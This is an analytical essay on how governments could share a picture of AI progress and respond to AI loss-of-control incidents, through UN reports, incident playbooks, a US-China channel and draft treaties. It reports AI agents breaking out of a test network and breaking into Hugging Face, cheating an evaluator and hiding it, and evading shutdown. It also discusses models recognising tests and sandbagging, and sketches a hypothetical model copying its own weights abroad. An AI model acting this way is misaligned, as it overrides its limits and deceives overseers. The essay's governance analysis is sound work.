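Two international projects try to give governments a common account of AI. World leaders commissioned one of them, the *International AI Safety Report*, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and over 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China but not the United States. The report summarises existing research on the most capable general-purpose AI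 systems and makes no policy recommendations. AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commented on drafts.

Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A government that relies on their report should therefore treat a fast takeoff as a real possibility, though the report doesn't estimate how likely one is.

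The second project is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up on 26 August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must produce one report a year and may add short thematic briefs when they see a need, but they must not prescribe policy. Their task is to analyse existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to company data. It also excludes military AI, which is probably what a rival government most wants to know about.

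States had agreed to create such a panel in September 2024. It first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told a United Nations briefing that the members had written the report in about a month and a half. Since writing took up only a small part of the 21 months between the decision to create the panel and its first findings, a body of this kind has to exist before an emergency to be useful in one.

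The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also describes laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and concludes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Most countries, including many rich ones, do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, so the panel may be their officials' best source. The American and Chinese governments can learn more from their own companies and agencies, so the report is useful to them mainly because each knows what the other has been told.

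The scientific panel has so far not produced more disagreement than consensus, which *International AI Institutions*, the literature review mentioned earlier, warned such a panel might do. Its members include two Americans and two Chinese, and Ressa told reporters that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Findings reached this way are hard to dismiss as alarmism, but the early signs of a takeoff would almost certainly be contested, and the panel would tend to leave them out until the evidence improved.

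Agreement between the panel and the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent bodies, because Bengio leads or co-leads both, at least two other panel members are senior advisers to the report, and both groups draw on the same published research.

### Receiving a report and accepting it

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the preliminary report by saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, *'The science is here'*). Every government has received the report and knows that the others have too. But in the two-state example, each government also has to expect the other to believe the evidence.

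Governments review draft reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and approve the summaries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This contributes to a cycle of six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. But when a government approves a summary, it also shows other governments that it accepts the contents. The AI panel can report every year partly because governments don't have to approve its publications, but this also means the publications don't show which governments accept the findings.

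The United States has given others reason to doubt that the picture of AI progress is shared. It did not block the resolution founding the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. But the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, later quoted an American representative as saying that the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The representative also complained that the choice of panel members had not been transparent. Some governments may instead worry about American influence, since four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

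A government can reject a panel's authority and still believe its findings, but its rivals have no easy way to tell. Washington and Beijing could fix this by each stating which findings they accept, without recognising the panel's authority. They might also exchange information directly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents, which could do more for their shared awareness than a report addressed to the whole world.

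### From a break-in to a UN brief

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested how quickly the UN panel could respond. OpenAI was running a benchmark of hacking ability on several of its models, with some of their usual refusals removed. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models had no direct access to the internet and could only install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online. They then worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the benchmark, and they broke into its systems to get them without being told to.

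On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had moved through several of the company's clusters over a weekend, most likely that of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face staff had detected the intrusion earlier in the week of the report but still did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. OpenAI's employees had been unaware of the break-in for several days, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

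On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a thematic brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief traces the trouble to before the break-in. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and tests had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

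| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the agents' first violations to detection of the break-in | May to the week of 13 July | 6 to 11 weeks |
| From detection to public disclosure | Week of 13 July to 16 July | A few days |
| From disclosure to OpenAI's statement that its models were responsible | 16 to 21 July | 5 days |
| From OpenAI's statement to the UN brief | 21 July to 21 September | 62 days |

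The brief came 67 days after the first public disclosure. At this speed, a brief could easily arrive after a fast takeoff ended. The panel might be able to work faster, since it timed the publication for the week when world leaders met in New York. It had also waited for useful evidence, including an investigation by METR.

The weeks before detection are more worrying. When the panel presented its preliminary report on 1 July, OpenAI's agents had been breaking the rules since May. The report described such behaviour mostly as something seen in laboratories and did not mention these agents, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the rule-breaking.

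A different risk arose in the five days after the disclosure, when the world knew that an AI system had attacked a prominent American company but not whose system it was. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. In a tense period, a government might have suspected a foreign intelligence service and acted on that suspicion. A quick, credible statement that a company had lost control of its own test would have been valuable to every other state, even without any analysis.

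In September, the panel could add an interpretation. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict that a severe case will occur.

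Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute this interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object that the panel presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary legal liability. This is a little unfair, since the panel names overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But the panel is more concerned that training can produce misaligned goals, and the critics disagree with it about that. Governments could disagree in the same way. A government that blames careless engineers will want stricter liability and may see no reason to slow its own companies, which it considers more careful. The restraint in the two-state example therefore requires both states to agree on the danger as well as on what happened.

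### Old figures and hidden models

Reports on AI go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a figure that was correct in one annual report would be too low by a factor of three to eight when the next came out. During a takeoff, the doublings would come even faster. The preliminary figures from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) ran only to May, and the panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

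Much of what governments need from these reports goes out of date more slowly. A definition of loss of control will still be usable next year, and so will a documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative. If states have already accepted that such attacks can happen, they can go straight to checking whether the next report of one is true. They would also need the same definitions to agree in advance on what should trigger a response.

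Thematic briefs can shorten the delay, but they are less reliable than the annual reports because they undergo less scientific scrutiny. More modest publications can come out even faster. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is dated 20 July, four days after the disclosure. But an AI system wrote its summary, which does not represent the official views of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, so a suspicious government would be unlikely to change its policy because of it. The UN panel could publish a few confirmed facts within days, under its members' names, and follow with its interpretation weeks later.

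The harder problem is that companies use their best models internally before they release them. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Outside researchers could not have tested it, so a panel limited to existing research would have had nothing to summarise about it. The gap matters most in a takeoff driven by AI systems doing AI research, because those systems would be working inside companies.

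Independent evaluators can narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what governments know. After the break-in, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to assess how its models had behaved. The UN brief then included METR's findings, so information from inside the company reached every government without a UN inspection. But OpenAI invited the evaluators only after the break-in, and a company can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the acceleration of Anthropic's research. For this route to work in a takeoff, evaluators would need access from the start and a right to pass on certain findings, both of which national law could provide. The Chinese and American governments would still have to trust evaluators from each other's countries.

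Mandatory incident reports are the other common proposal. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) covers a Security Council meeting at which Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for incident reporting systems. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did.

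A duty to report would have saved at most about a week in July, because Hugging Face voluntarily went public within days and OpenAI followed five days later. The longer delay came earlier, when OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing and so could not have reported it. A duty to report would therefore have to come with a duty to monitor models during training and testing.

Reporting would do more for smaller incidents, which companies have little reason to publicise. While reviewing the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter a few accounts at other services, in some cases during unrelated tests. Any one of these incidents might look like a minor security lapse. The UN panel points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, and a shared register would let someone examine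 them together. Countries would first need to agree on what counts as an incident, or some would report events that others treated as software bugs.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators with full access could still get the wrong answer if models behave well only when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so dangerous abilities might go undetected before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

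That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. If it also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart, and the test results would remain informative. The danger grows with the difference between the two rates. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests but only 5% of ordinary jobs could behave well in nearly all the tests and differently in nearly all its ordinary work.

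A shared picture built on such tests could be worse than none. In the two-state example, a false reassurance from a trusted body could lead both governments at once to raise the value they place on winning from 3 back to 5. Without the report, at least one of them might have stayed cautious.

Models can fake test scores more easily than records of what they have done. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which would have been just as revealing if the models had passed every safety test beforehand. This is a good argument for Delangue's proposal to share full records, although companies will worry about exposing trade secrets and details of attacks that others could copy. The panel could also give more weight to incidents than to test results when it judges how well people can control AI. But incidents come to light only when an AI system does something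 that someone notices. A system that hid its aims until it could win would pass its tests and cause no recorded incidents, so the shared picture would falsely reassure every government.

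## What response can states negotiate in advance?

After an incident is discovered, governments that agree on what happened still have to decide how to respond. A response playbook lets them make that decision in advance. Diplomats can take two years to write one, because during the emergency officials only have to check whether the agreed conditions are met and carry out the plan.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found that governments lack a common framework for responding when people lose control of an AI system. They also found no clear threshold for launching an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem.

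### What a playbook has to settle

A playbook needs a trigger and someone with the right to declare that it has occurred. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the choice of who decides as a fundamentally institutional problem. If only the state that hosts the AI system can make the declaration, it may keep quiet to protect its industry. If any state can make it, a rival could declare an emergency to halt a competitor's project. One compromise would let any party declare a low-level alert, which would oblige the host to answer questions. Only the host or a standing group of experts from several countries could declare anything stronger.

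Each government also needs contact points, meaning officials on duty day and night who know the plan and can reach both their foreign counterparts and their own head of government. AI companies and data centres need contact points too, because diplomats cannot shut down AI systems themselves.

The plan then lists what each state will do, which will vary with governments' powers and levels of preparation. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the US government's AI Action Plan left questions about implementation and legal authority unresolved. Other states can put little trust in an American promise to stop a company's models within an hour until it is clear who may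 give the order.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents into three classes of severity to keep the response in proportion. Governments will accept strong measures more readily if a response plan limits them. The plan could confine a shutdown to certain types of system, forbid foreign experts to copy code, and end every measure after 72 hours unless the participating states renew it. A state whose data centre is under suspicion will want the plan to rule out an attack on the site.

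Drills show whether people can follow the plan. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies regularly practice their own escalation procedures. RAND's Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series simulates a meeting of the senior American officials who would recommend the government's response to a crisis. An exercise that included Chinese officials would also test whether both governments interpret the same trigger in the same way.

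The return to normal may be the hardest part of a response plan to write, because an escaped AI system could leave copies that nobody has found. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides recovery into four layers: stopping the harmful process, then regaining control of the system, then restoring damaged software and data, and finally repairing the effects on society. Officials can judge within hours whether the first is done, but may need days or weeks to judge the second and years to judge the last. A plan that kept data centres shut until society had recovered might never end, so its drafters would have to choose an earlier point for reopening them, such as after a month of confirmed control without new signs of trouble.

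### Which incidents should cross borders

Most AI incidents need no international response, and people would soon stop using a plan that treated them all as emergencies. Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, set out to identify the incidents that do need one. They reviewed Californian and European AI rules and the reporting systems of other fields, including finance, public health and nuclear power. They considered 27 criteria and kept eight, which an assessor applies in order.

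| Question | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue, since the framework excludes no field |
| 3. Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model leaked, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene, correct or shut down the system? | If any answer is yes, escalate at once |
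| 4. Does the incident share a cause with others? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised type reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Does containing the spread, or responding to it, require international coordination? | If so, escalate |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have effects in other countries that require coordination? | If so, escalate |
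| 8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a poorly controlled risk? | If so, send an alert; if not, discard |

An escalation mobilises other governments, while an alert only gives them information or offers help. When officials cannot yet tell whether harm is reversible, Gomez and colleagues want them to assume the worst case that fits the evidence and revise that assumption later. If officials wrongly downgrade an incident in its first hours, they could permanently lose a chance to act.

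For a takeoff, the immediate triggers matter most because they do not require anyone to have been hurt. A developer cannot see what happens to its model's weights after they leave its systems, so a rule that applies only after confirmed harm will usually apply too late. California's SB 53 has this flaw. It generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. There is an exception for models that deceive their developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An AI system that escaped and then avoided attention might fall outside the law until it injured someone.

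Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One of the escalated cases was a campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. One of the discarded cases was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets. The framework doesn't exclude any field, but the researchers expect defence channels to handle military incidents in practice. That would leave a gap if the most dangerous AI project in a takeoff belonged to an army.

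They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The break-in at Hugging Face, three months after their paper, shows how easily that could happen. For the first five days, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose models were responsible, so nobody could say whether the developer had control of them. Even afterwards, one government could argue that OpenAI had been able to shut its models down all along but had not noticed a reason to, in which case governments would still have to work through the remaining questions. Another could reply that a developer unaware of an attack has no confirmed ability to stop it, in which case governments would escalate immediately.

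Negotiators could remove this ambiguity with a narrower rule that triggers an escalation whenever an AI system enters another organisation's computers without a person's instruction. They would find more ambiguities by applying the criteria to past incidents together, before either side has a stake in the result.

### One emergency, hour by hour

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company notices unexplained traffic leaving its research cluster. A model has copied its own weights to rented servers in Ireland, Singapore and China. The company can shut down its own cluster immediately, but only people in those three countries can reach the copies. The times in the table are invented, on the assumption that the copies stay where they are.

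| Step | Without a playbook | With a playbook | Can a plan shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer notices the traffic | Hour 0 | Hour 0 | No |
| Company works out what left and where it went | Hour 10 | Hour 10 | No |
| Company tells its government | Hour 20 | Hour 11 | Yes |
| Washington declares an international emergency | Hour 44 | Hour 13 | Yes |
| The right officials abroad receive the warning | Hour 56 | Hour 14 | Yes |
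| Their experts check the evidence | Hour 80 | Hour 26 | Partly |
| Their governments approve a response | Hour 152 | Hour 28 | Yes |
| Data centre staff isolate the servers | Hour 158 | Hour 34 | No |
| Investigators confirm that no other copies exist | Weeks later | Weeks later | No |

Without a playbook, the company's lawyers spend ten hours on whether they have to report the leak, and agencies in Washington spend a day on which of them is in charge. The warning reaches a desk officer in each foreign ministry, who has to find a colleague who can understand it. Chinese experts ask for logs that the company considers secret, and wait 12 hours for permission before starting 12 hours of analysis. Approval takes another three days, partly because officials in Beijing suspect a trick to get a look inside a Chinese cloud company.

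With a playbook, leaked weights are on the list of immediate triggers, so the company has nothing to debate. The duty officers already know each other, and the playbook lists which logs to send. Their governments have agreed in advance to isolate any server that holds leaked weights, so the officials in charge only need to confirm that a server holds them.

In both versions, technical work takes 28 hours: ten to trace the leak, 12 to check the evidence and six to isolate the servers. The playbook cuts everything else from 130 hours to six, so it changes the outcome only if the warning time is between 34 and 158 hours. If the copies could get beyond reach within a day, both responses would be too late, and if they needed two weeks, governments could manage without a plan. Real emergencies would have different figures, but each would have a similar range, and the technical work would set its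 lower end.

Data centres could finish isolating the servers at hour 20 instead of hour 34 if governments had them start as soon as the warning arrived, before checking the evidence. The Chinese operator would then be cutting off customers on an American company's word. Beijing might accept that for a few named servers and half a day, but it would be very unlikely to halt the whole Chinese AI industry on the same basis.

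Some incidents would be too fast even for this. Gomez and colleagues observe that cross-border coordination takes hours to days, and that when harm spreads faster, containment depends on automatic mechanisms already in place. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Cloud companies could install a similar mechanism that isolates a machine on receiving an authenticated alert. States can negotiate the rules for this mechanism slowly, but engineers would have to build it before the emergency.

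### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on one part of a playbook. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

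In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

The US and Chinese governments have not publicly explained what makes an incident serious enough for an alert, who will staff the channel, or what happens after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). There is therefore no public deadline for a reply. Officials may have settled some of this in private. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and Trump said at the time that he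 was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that a first round of the dialogue had already taken place in September as part of trade talks. The Chinese statement scheduled the next round for November, and the American statement promised it by then. Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. It is unclear whether they went ahead.

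In the hypothetical emergency above, a working channel would save 11 of the 124 hours that the full playbook saves, because no one would have to search for the right official to warn. The long delays come from declaring the emergency and approving a response, and the two governments have announced nothing that addresses those.

A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. During the five days in July when nobody knew whose AI had attacked Hugging Face, an American official could have used the channel to ask whether Beijing was involved, and a Chinese official could have denied it. Washington might not have believed the denial. Officials are more likely to believe people they have dealt with many times before, which is a reason to use the channel for small incidents too.

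Frequent use would also make it harder for governments to avoid reporting an incident by deciding it was not "serious". They will be tempted to do so because a government that sends an alert reveals that it has lost control of something, and perhaps how capable that thing is. If both sides had to report every incident above a low bar, each report would reveal less and cause less alarm, and failing to report would be harder to excuse.

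### Treaties drafted and left unsigned

A halt to AI training, unlike a phone line, only works if states agree on what to do next. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that an enforceable treaty is politically untenable for the United States and China today. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry internationally, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting model weights and training. A crisis might change both governments' minds, so the paper recommends writing treaties now and leaving them unsigned until one occurs.

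In this design, states agree on a fixed core that covers the treaty's scope, main obligations, technical definitions and implementation, and, in general terms, how to handle violations. The design also includes interchangeable modules for different sectors, institutions and kinds of damage, so governments could use one set after an AI-assisted biological attack and another after a market collapse. Agreed "red lines", which describe unacceptable risks, would activate particular protocols.

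Wilkinson and colleagues would rely on existing enforcement mechanisms where possible, since building new ones takes time. International organisations can also prepare protocols under their current mandates, without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

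Even an unsigned draft agreement saves time in a crisis, because ministries have already read the text, lawyers have settled what "training run" means in Chinese and English, and each government knows which clauses the others dislike. The paper gives the example of an amendment on refrigerant gases that American officials had drafted years before states adopted it in 2016.

The draft treaty deliberately leaves the worst disputes, over enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve it, because trying to settle them now might stop the drafting altogether. In an AI emergency, governments would then have to decide who may enter whose data centres, whose companies bear the losses and who can order a shutdown. Those decisions could take up most of the three days that governments spent approving a response in the example above.

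The bargaining may even get harder. Before a takeoff, neither government knows for certain which will be ahead, so each has some reason to accept rules that would protect the loser. Once one has the lead, every week of negotiation may extend it, and its diplomats can always prolong the talks by reopening another clause. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that using a draft would still depend on political will at the time.

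Their design also serves a somewhat different purpose, which is to help good rules emerge after a crisis, as new banking rules did after 2008. A takeoff that lasts weeks may leave people unable to negotiate afterward.

Governments could sign earlier and leave the obligations dormant until a trigger occurs, but they would then have to make the whole decision now, including how to enforce the obligations. A mixture seems more realistic. States could sign the modules that require little sacrifice, such as notification, contact points and the brief isolation of named servers, and leave a general halt to training in draft. The signed parts could at least give them a few days to argue about the rest.

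### A convention on the intelligence explosion

The Forethought proposal for a one-month pause combines a trigger with a treaty conference. The philosopher William MacAskill sets it out in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought lists under 26 January 2026. A version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 February. The note is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which the group describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

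In *Idea*, the forum version, MacAskill (2026) proposes a threshold to mark the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when it has been reached, using tests of AI ability, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The threshold should come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and before one country is far more powerful than all the others. It should also be late enough that politicians can see the explosion is near and AI systems can help people think through what to do.

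The panel's declaration starts the American pause and the conference. To send delegates, countries must show that they have paused too, and they must refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. The treaties would cover further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say, since it would not agree otherwise.

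He argues that a declared threshold turns a gradual process into a single moment around which politicians and the public can organise. A country with a lead of more than a month should also be able to give up a month and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. That lead would leave plenty of room, though a smaller one would not.

MacAskill concedes that the plan does not help in a takeoff of days or weeks, unless states agree beforehand to start the pause automatically. Even an automatic pause works only if the declaration is quick. If a takeoff lasts three weeks and the panel needs two to gather evidence from companies and agree on what it means, two-thirds of the takeoff is over before the pause begins. A standing panel with live access to company data might decide in a day or two. The UN's scientific panel, which has no such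 access, needed 62 days for its brief on the OpenAI incident, although nobody had asked it to hurry.

A month's halt to large training runs, like Anthropic's delay to its pretraining, would achieve little if AI systems went on doing research. A useful pause would also cover research and experiments, though companies might continue to serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from customer use inside data centres, which they cannot yet do reliably. Even a basic check of the largest sites could take much of the month.

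A month is very little time to negotiate half a dozen treaties. MacAskill expects much of the work to happen beforehand, because think tanks and governments would have a planned convention to prepare for. Chatham House's drafts would be the obvious material to start from. MacAskill also suggests that delegates could extend the pause, but the rule for extending it would give some countries a reason to stall. The leading country could prolong the talks until the month ends if development resumes by default afterwards. If the pause instead continues until everyone agrees, the countries behind gain from delay, since they can use the time to catch up by other means. Negotiators would need to settle this rule in advance, and it may be as contentious as any of the treaties.

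### False alarms and evasion

A trigger for a rare event will produce mostly false alarms, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose governments receive 1,000 incident reports in a year and only one describes the start of a real emergency. A trigger that catches 95% of real emergencies and wrongly fires on 2% of the other reports would produce about 20 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm was real would be about 4.5%.

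At those odds, a response is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 22 times as much harm in a real emergency as it causes each time it is used. Isolating a few servers for a day would easily pass that test. A worldwide halt to AI development might too, if the alternative were a catastrophe, but no government would keep ordering 20 a year. After the third or fourth false alarm, officials would start ignoring the trigger. The playbook should therefore begin with reversible steps that disrupt little, and reserve more disruptive ones until the evidence is stronger.

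Some false alarms could be deliberate. A government that is behind might fake an incident to make its rival pause, or an AI system might create one as a distraction. Authenticated messages would stop simple forgeries, but experts would still need to examine the logs.

Vague triggers cause a different failure. European law, for example, counts some breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights as serious AI incidents, but no official could assess such a breach in an hour. Gomez and Machado recommend in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that regulators define measurable substitutes for such terms before incidents occur. "The developer has lost control" might become "the developer has ordered the system to stop and it is still running after ten minutes".

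But precise triggers are easier to avoid. A company that wants to escape a pause can leave its best internal model untested, or release it only after the benchmark has gone out of date. It could also train the model to score just below the threshold. A model that recognises the test might hold its score down without being trained to. MacAskill's expert panel guards against this, since experts can see when a low score doesn't fit what the model is doing elsewhere. But experts can disagree, and governments can put pressure on them.

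A plan can use both measurement and expert judgement, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Crossing a numerical limit could automatically start a short hold, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the experts confirmed it. The experts could also call a hold if they saw other evidence of a problem, even when the numbers looked normal. MIRI's draft treaty uses much the same procedure for urgent changes to its thresholds.

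None of this works if a company hides the evidence, so the expected penalty for hiding it has to exceed what the company would lose by pausing. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than four times that loss. A leading developer in the middle of a takeoff might value a month's head start at more than any fine a court could collect. The penalty would then have to be something like the loss of its chips or prison for its executives, and national legislatures would need to pass laws allowing such penalties beforehand.

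## Have arrangements made in advance worked in earlier crises?

No government has yet had to use a plan for a runaway AI system, so the best evidence on whether such plans help comes from other emergencies. Bank regulators, health bodies and space agencies have all prepared for crises that later happened. Once a crisis began, officials relied heavily on the contacts, data and draft laws they already had. In the two best-documented cases, however, they did not take the main action their plans called for.

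### Three crises and four conditions

The Chatham House paper that recommends drafting treaties and leaving them unsigned draws on three crises, which Wilkinson and colleagues chose partly because the responses differed. Governments intervened heavily in the financial crisis of 2007–08, informal networks of experts led the response to the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and countries largely improvised during the COVID-19 pandemic.

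When the 2008 financial crisis began, central banks could already lend on a huge scale, and officials knew their foreign counterparts through existing forums, so emergency lending could start quickly. But regulators had no international framework for closing a failing global bank, and rescuing the banks took new laws. The US Congress passed its main rescue programme on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the House of Representatives had voted down an earlier version that week. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments handle a crisis best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. They acknowledge that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed.

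The WannaCry ransomware, which locked a computer's files and demanded payment to release them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. About a third of the health service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, found files locked. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre worked with private companies, largely through informal contacts. Some trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. That evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name that the program checked before it ran.

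Wilkinson and colleagues count this as a success within Britain, which later centralised its response to cyberattacks. That seems generous, because the fix would have prevented most of the damage but depended on thousands of organisations applying it, and nobody had planned the step that ended the attack. Little changed internationally afterwards, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

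Years before COVID-19, states had agreed in the International Health Regulations that the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare an international public health emergency. It did so on 30 January 2020, when nearly all known cases were still in China. The declaration worked as an alarm, but it did not commit any government to particular measures. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary restraint, China imposed mandatory quarantines and New Zealand tried to eliminate the disease. Official figures show more than seven million deaths, and estimates that include uncounted deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, and a weak WHO that could not enforce anything.

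Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once. The crisis hurt all the major powers, suitable institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and a few authorities could act without waiting for everyone else. Few of these conditions held in the pandemic. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on only three crises, whose outcomes were already known, while four conditions that can each be present or absent give 16 possible combinations. If the bank rescues had gone badly, a historian could have blamed the concentration of authority.

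They also judge success largely by whether lasting rules followed, but in a fast takeoff the response would have to succeed during the crisis. Shared harm may be the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because the country whose company is ahead may expect to gain from a takeoff while its rivals lose.

### A draft that waited for agreement

Hydrofluorocarbons are refrigerant gases that manufacturers adopted to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. American officials led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to phase them down. The draft was ready years before states agreed to an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues think having a draft ready sped up agreement. They also credit informal talks, held alongside the official ones, in which countries could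 explore ideas without committing themselves.

The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft can stay useful until the politics change. Nobody knows how long the negotiations would have taken without one, so any estimate of the time it saved is a guess. Countries also still had to bargain over the terms, and the final amendment gave different groups of them different timetables. It took effect only at the start of 2019.

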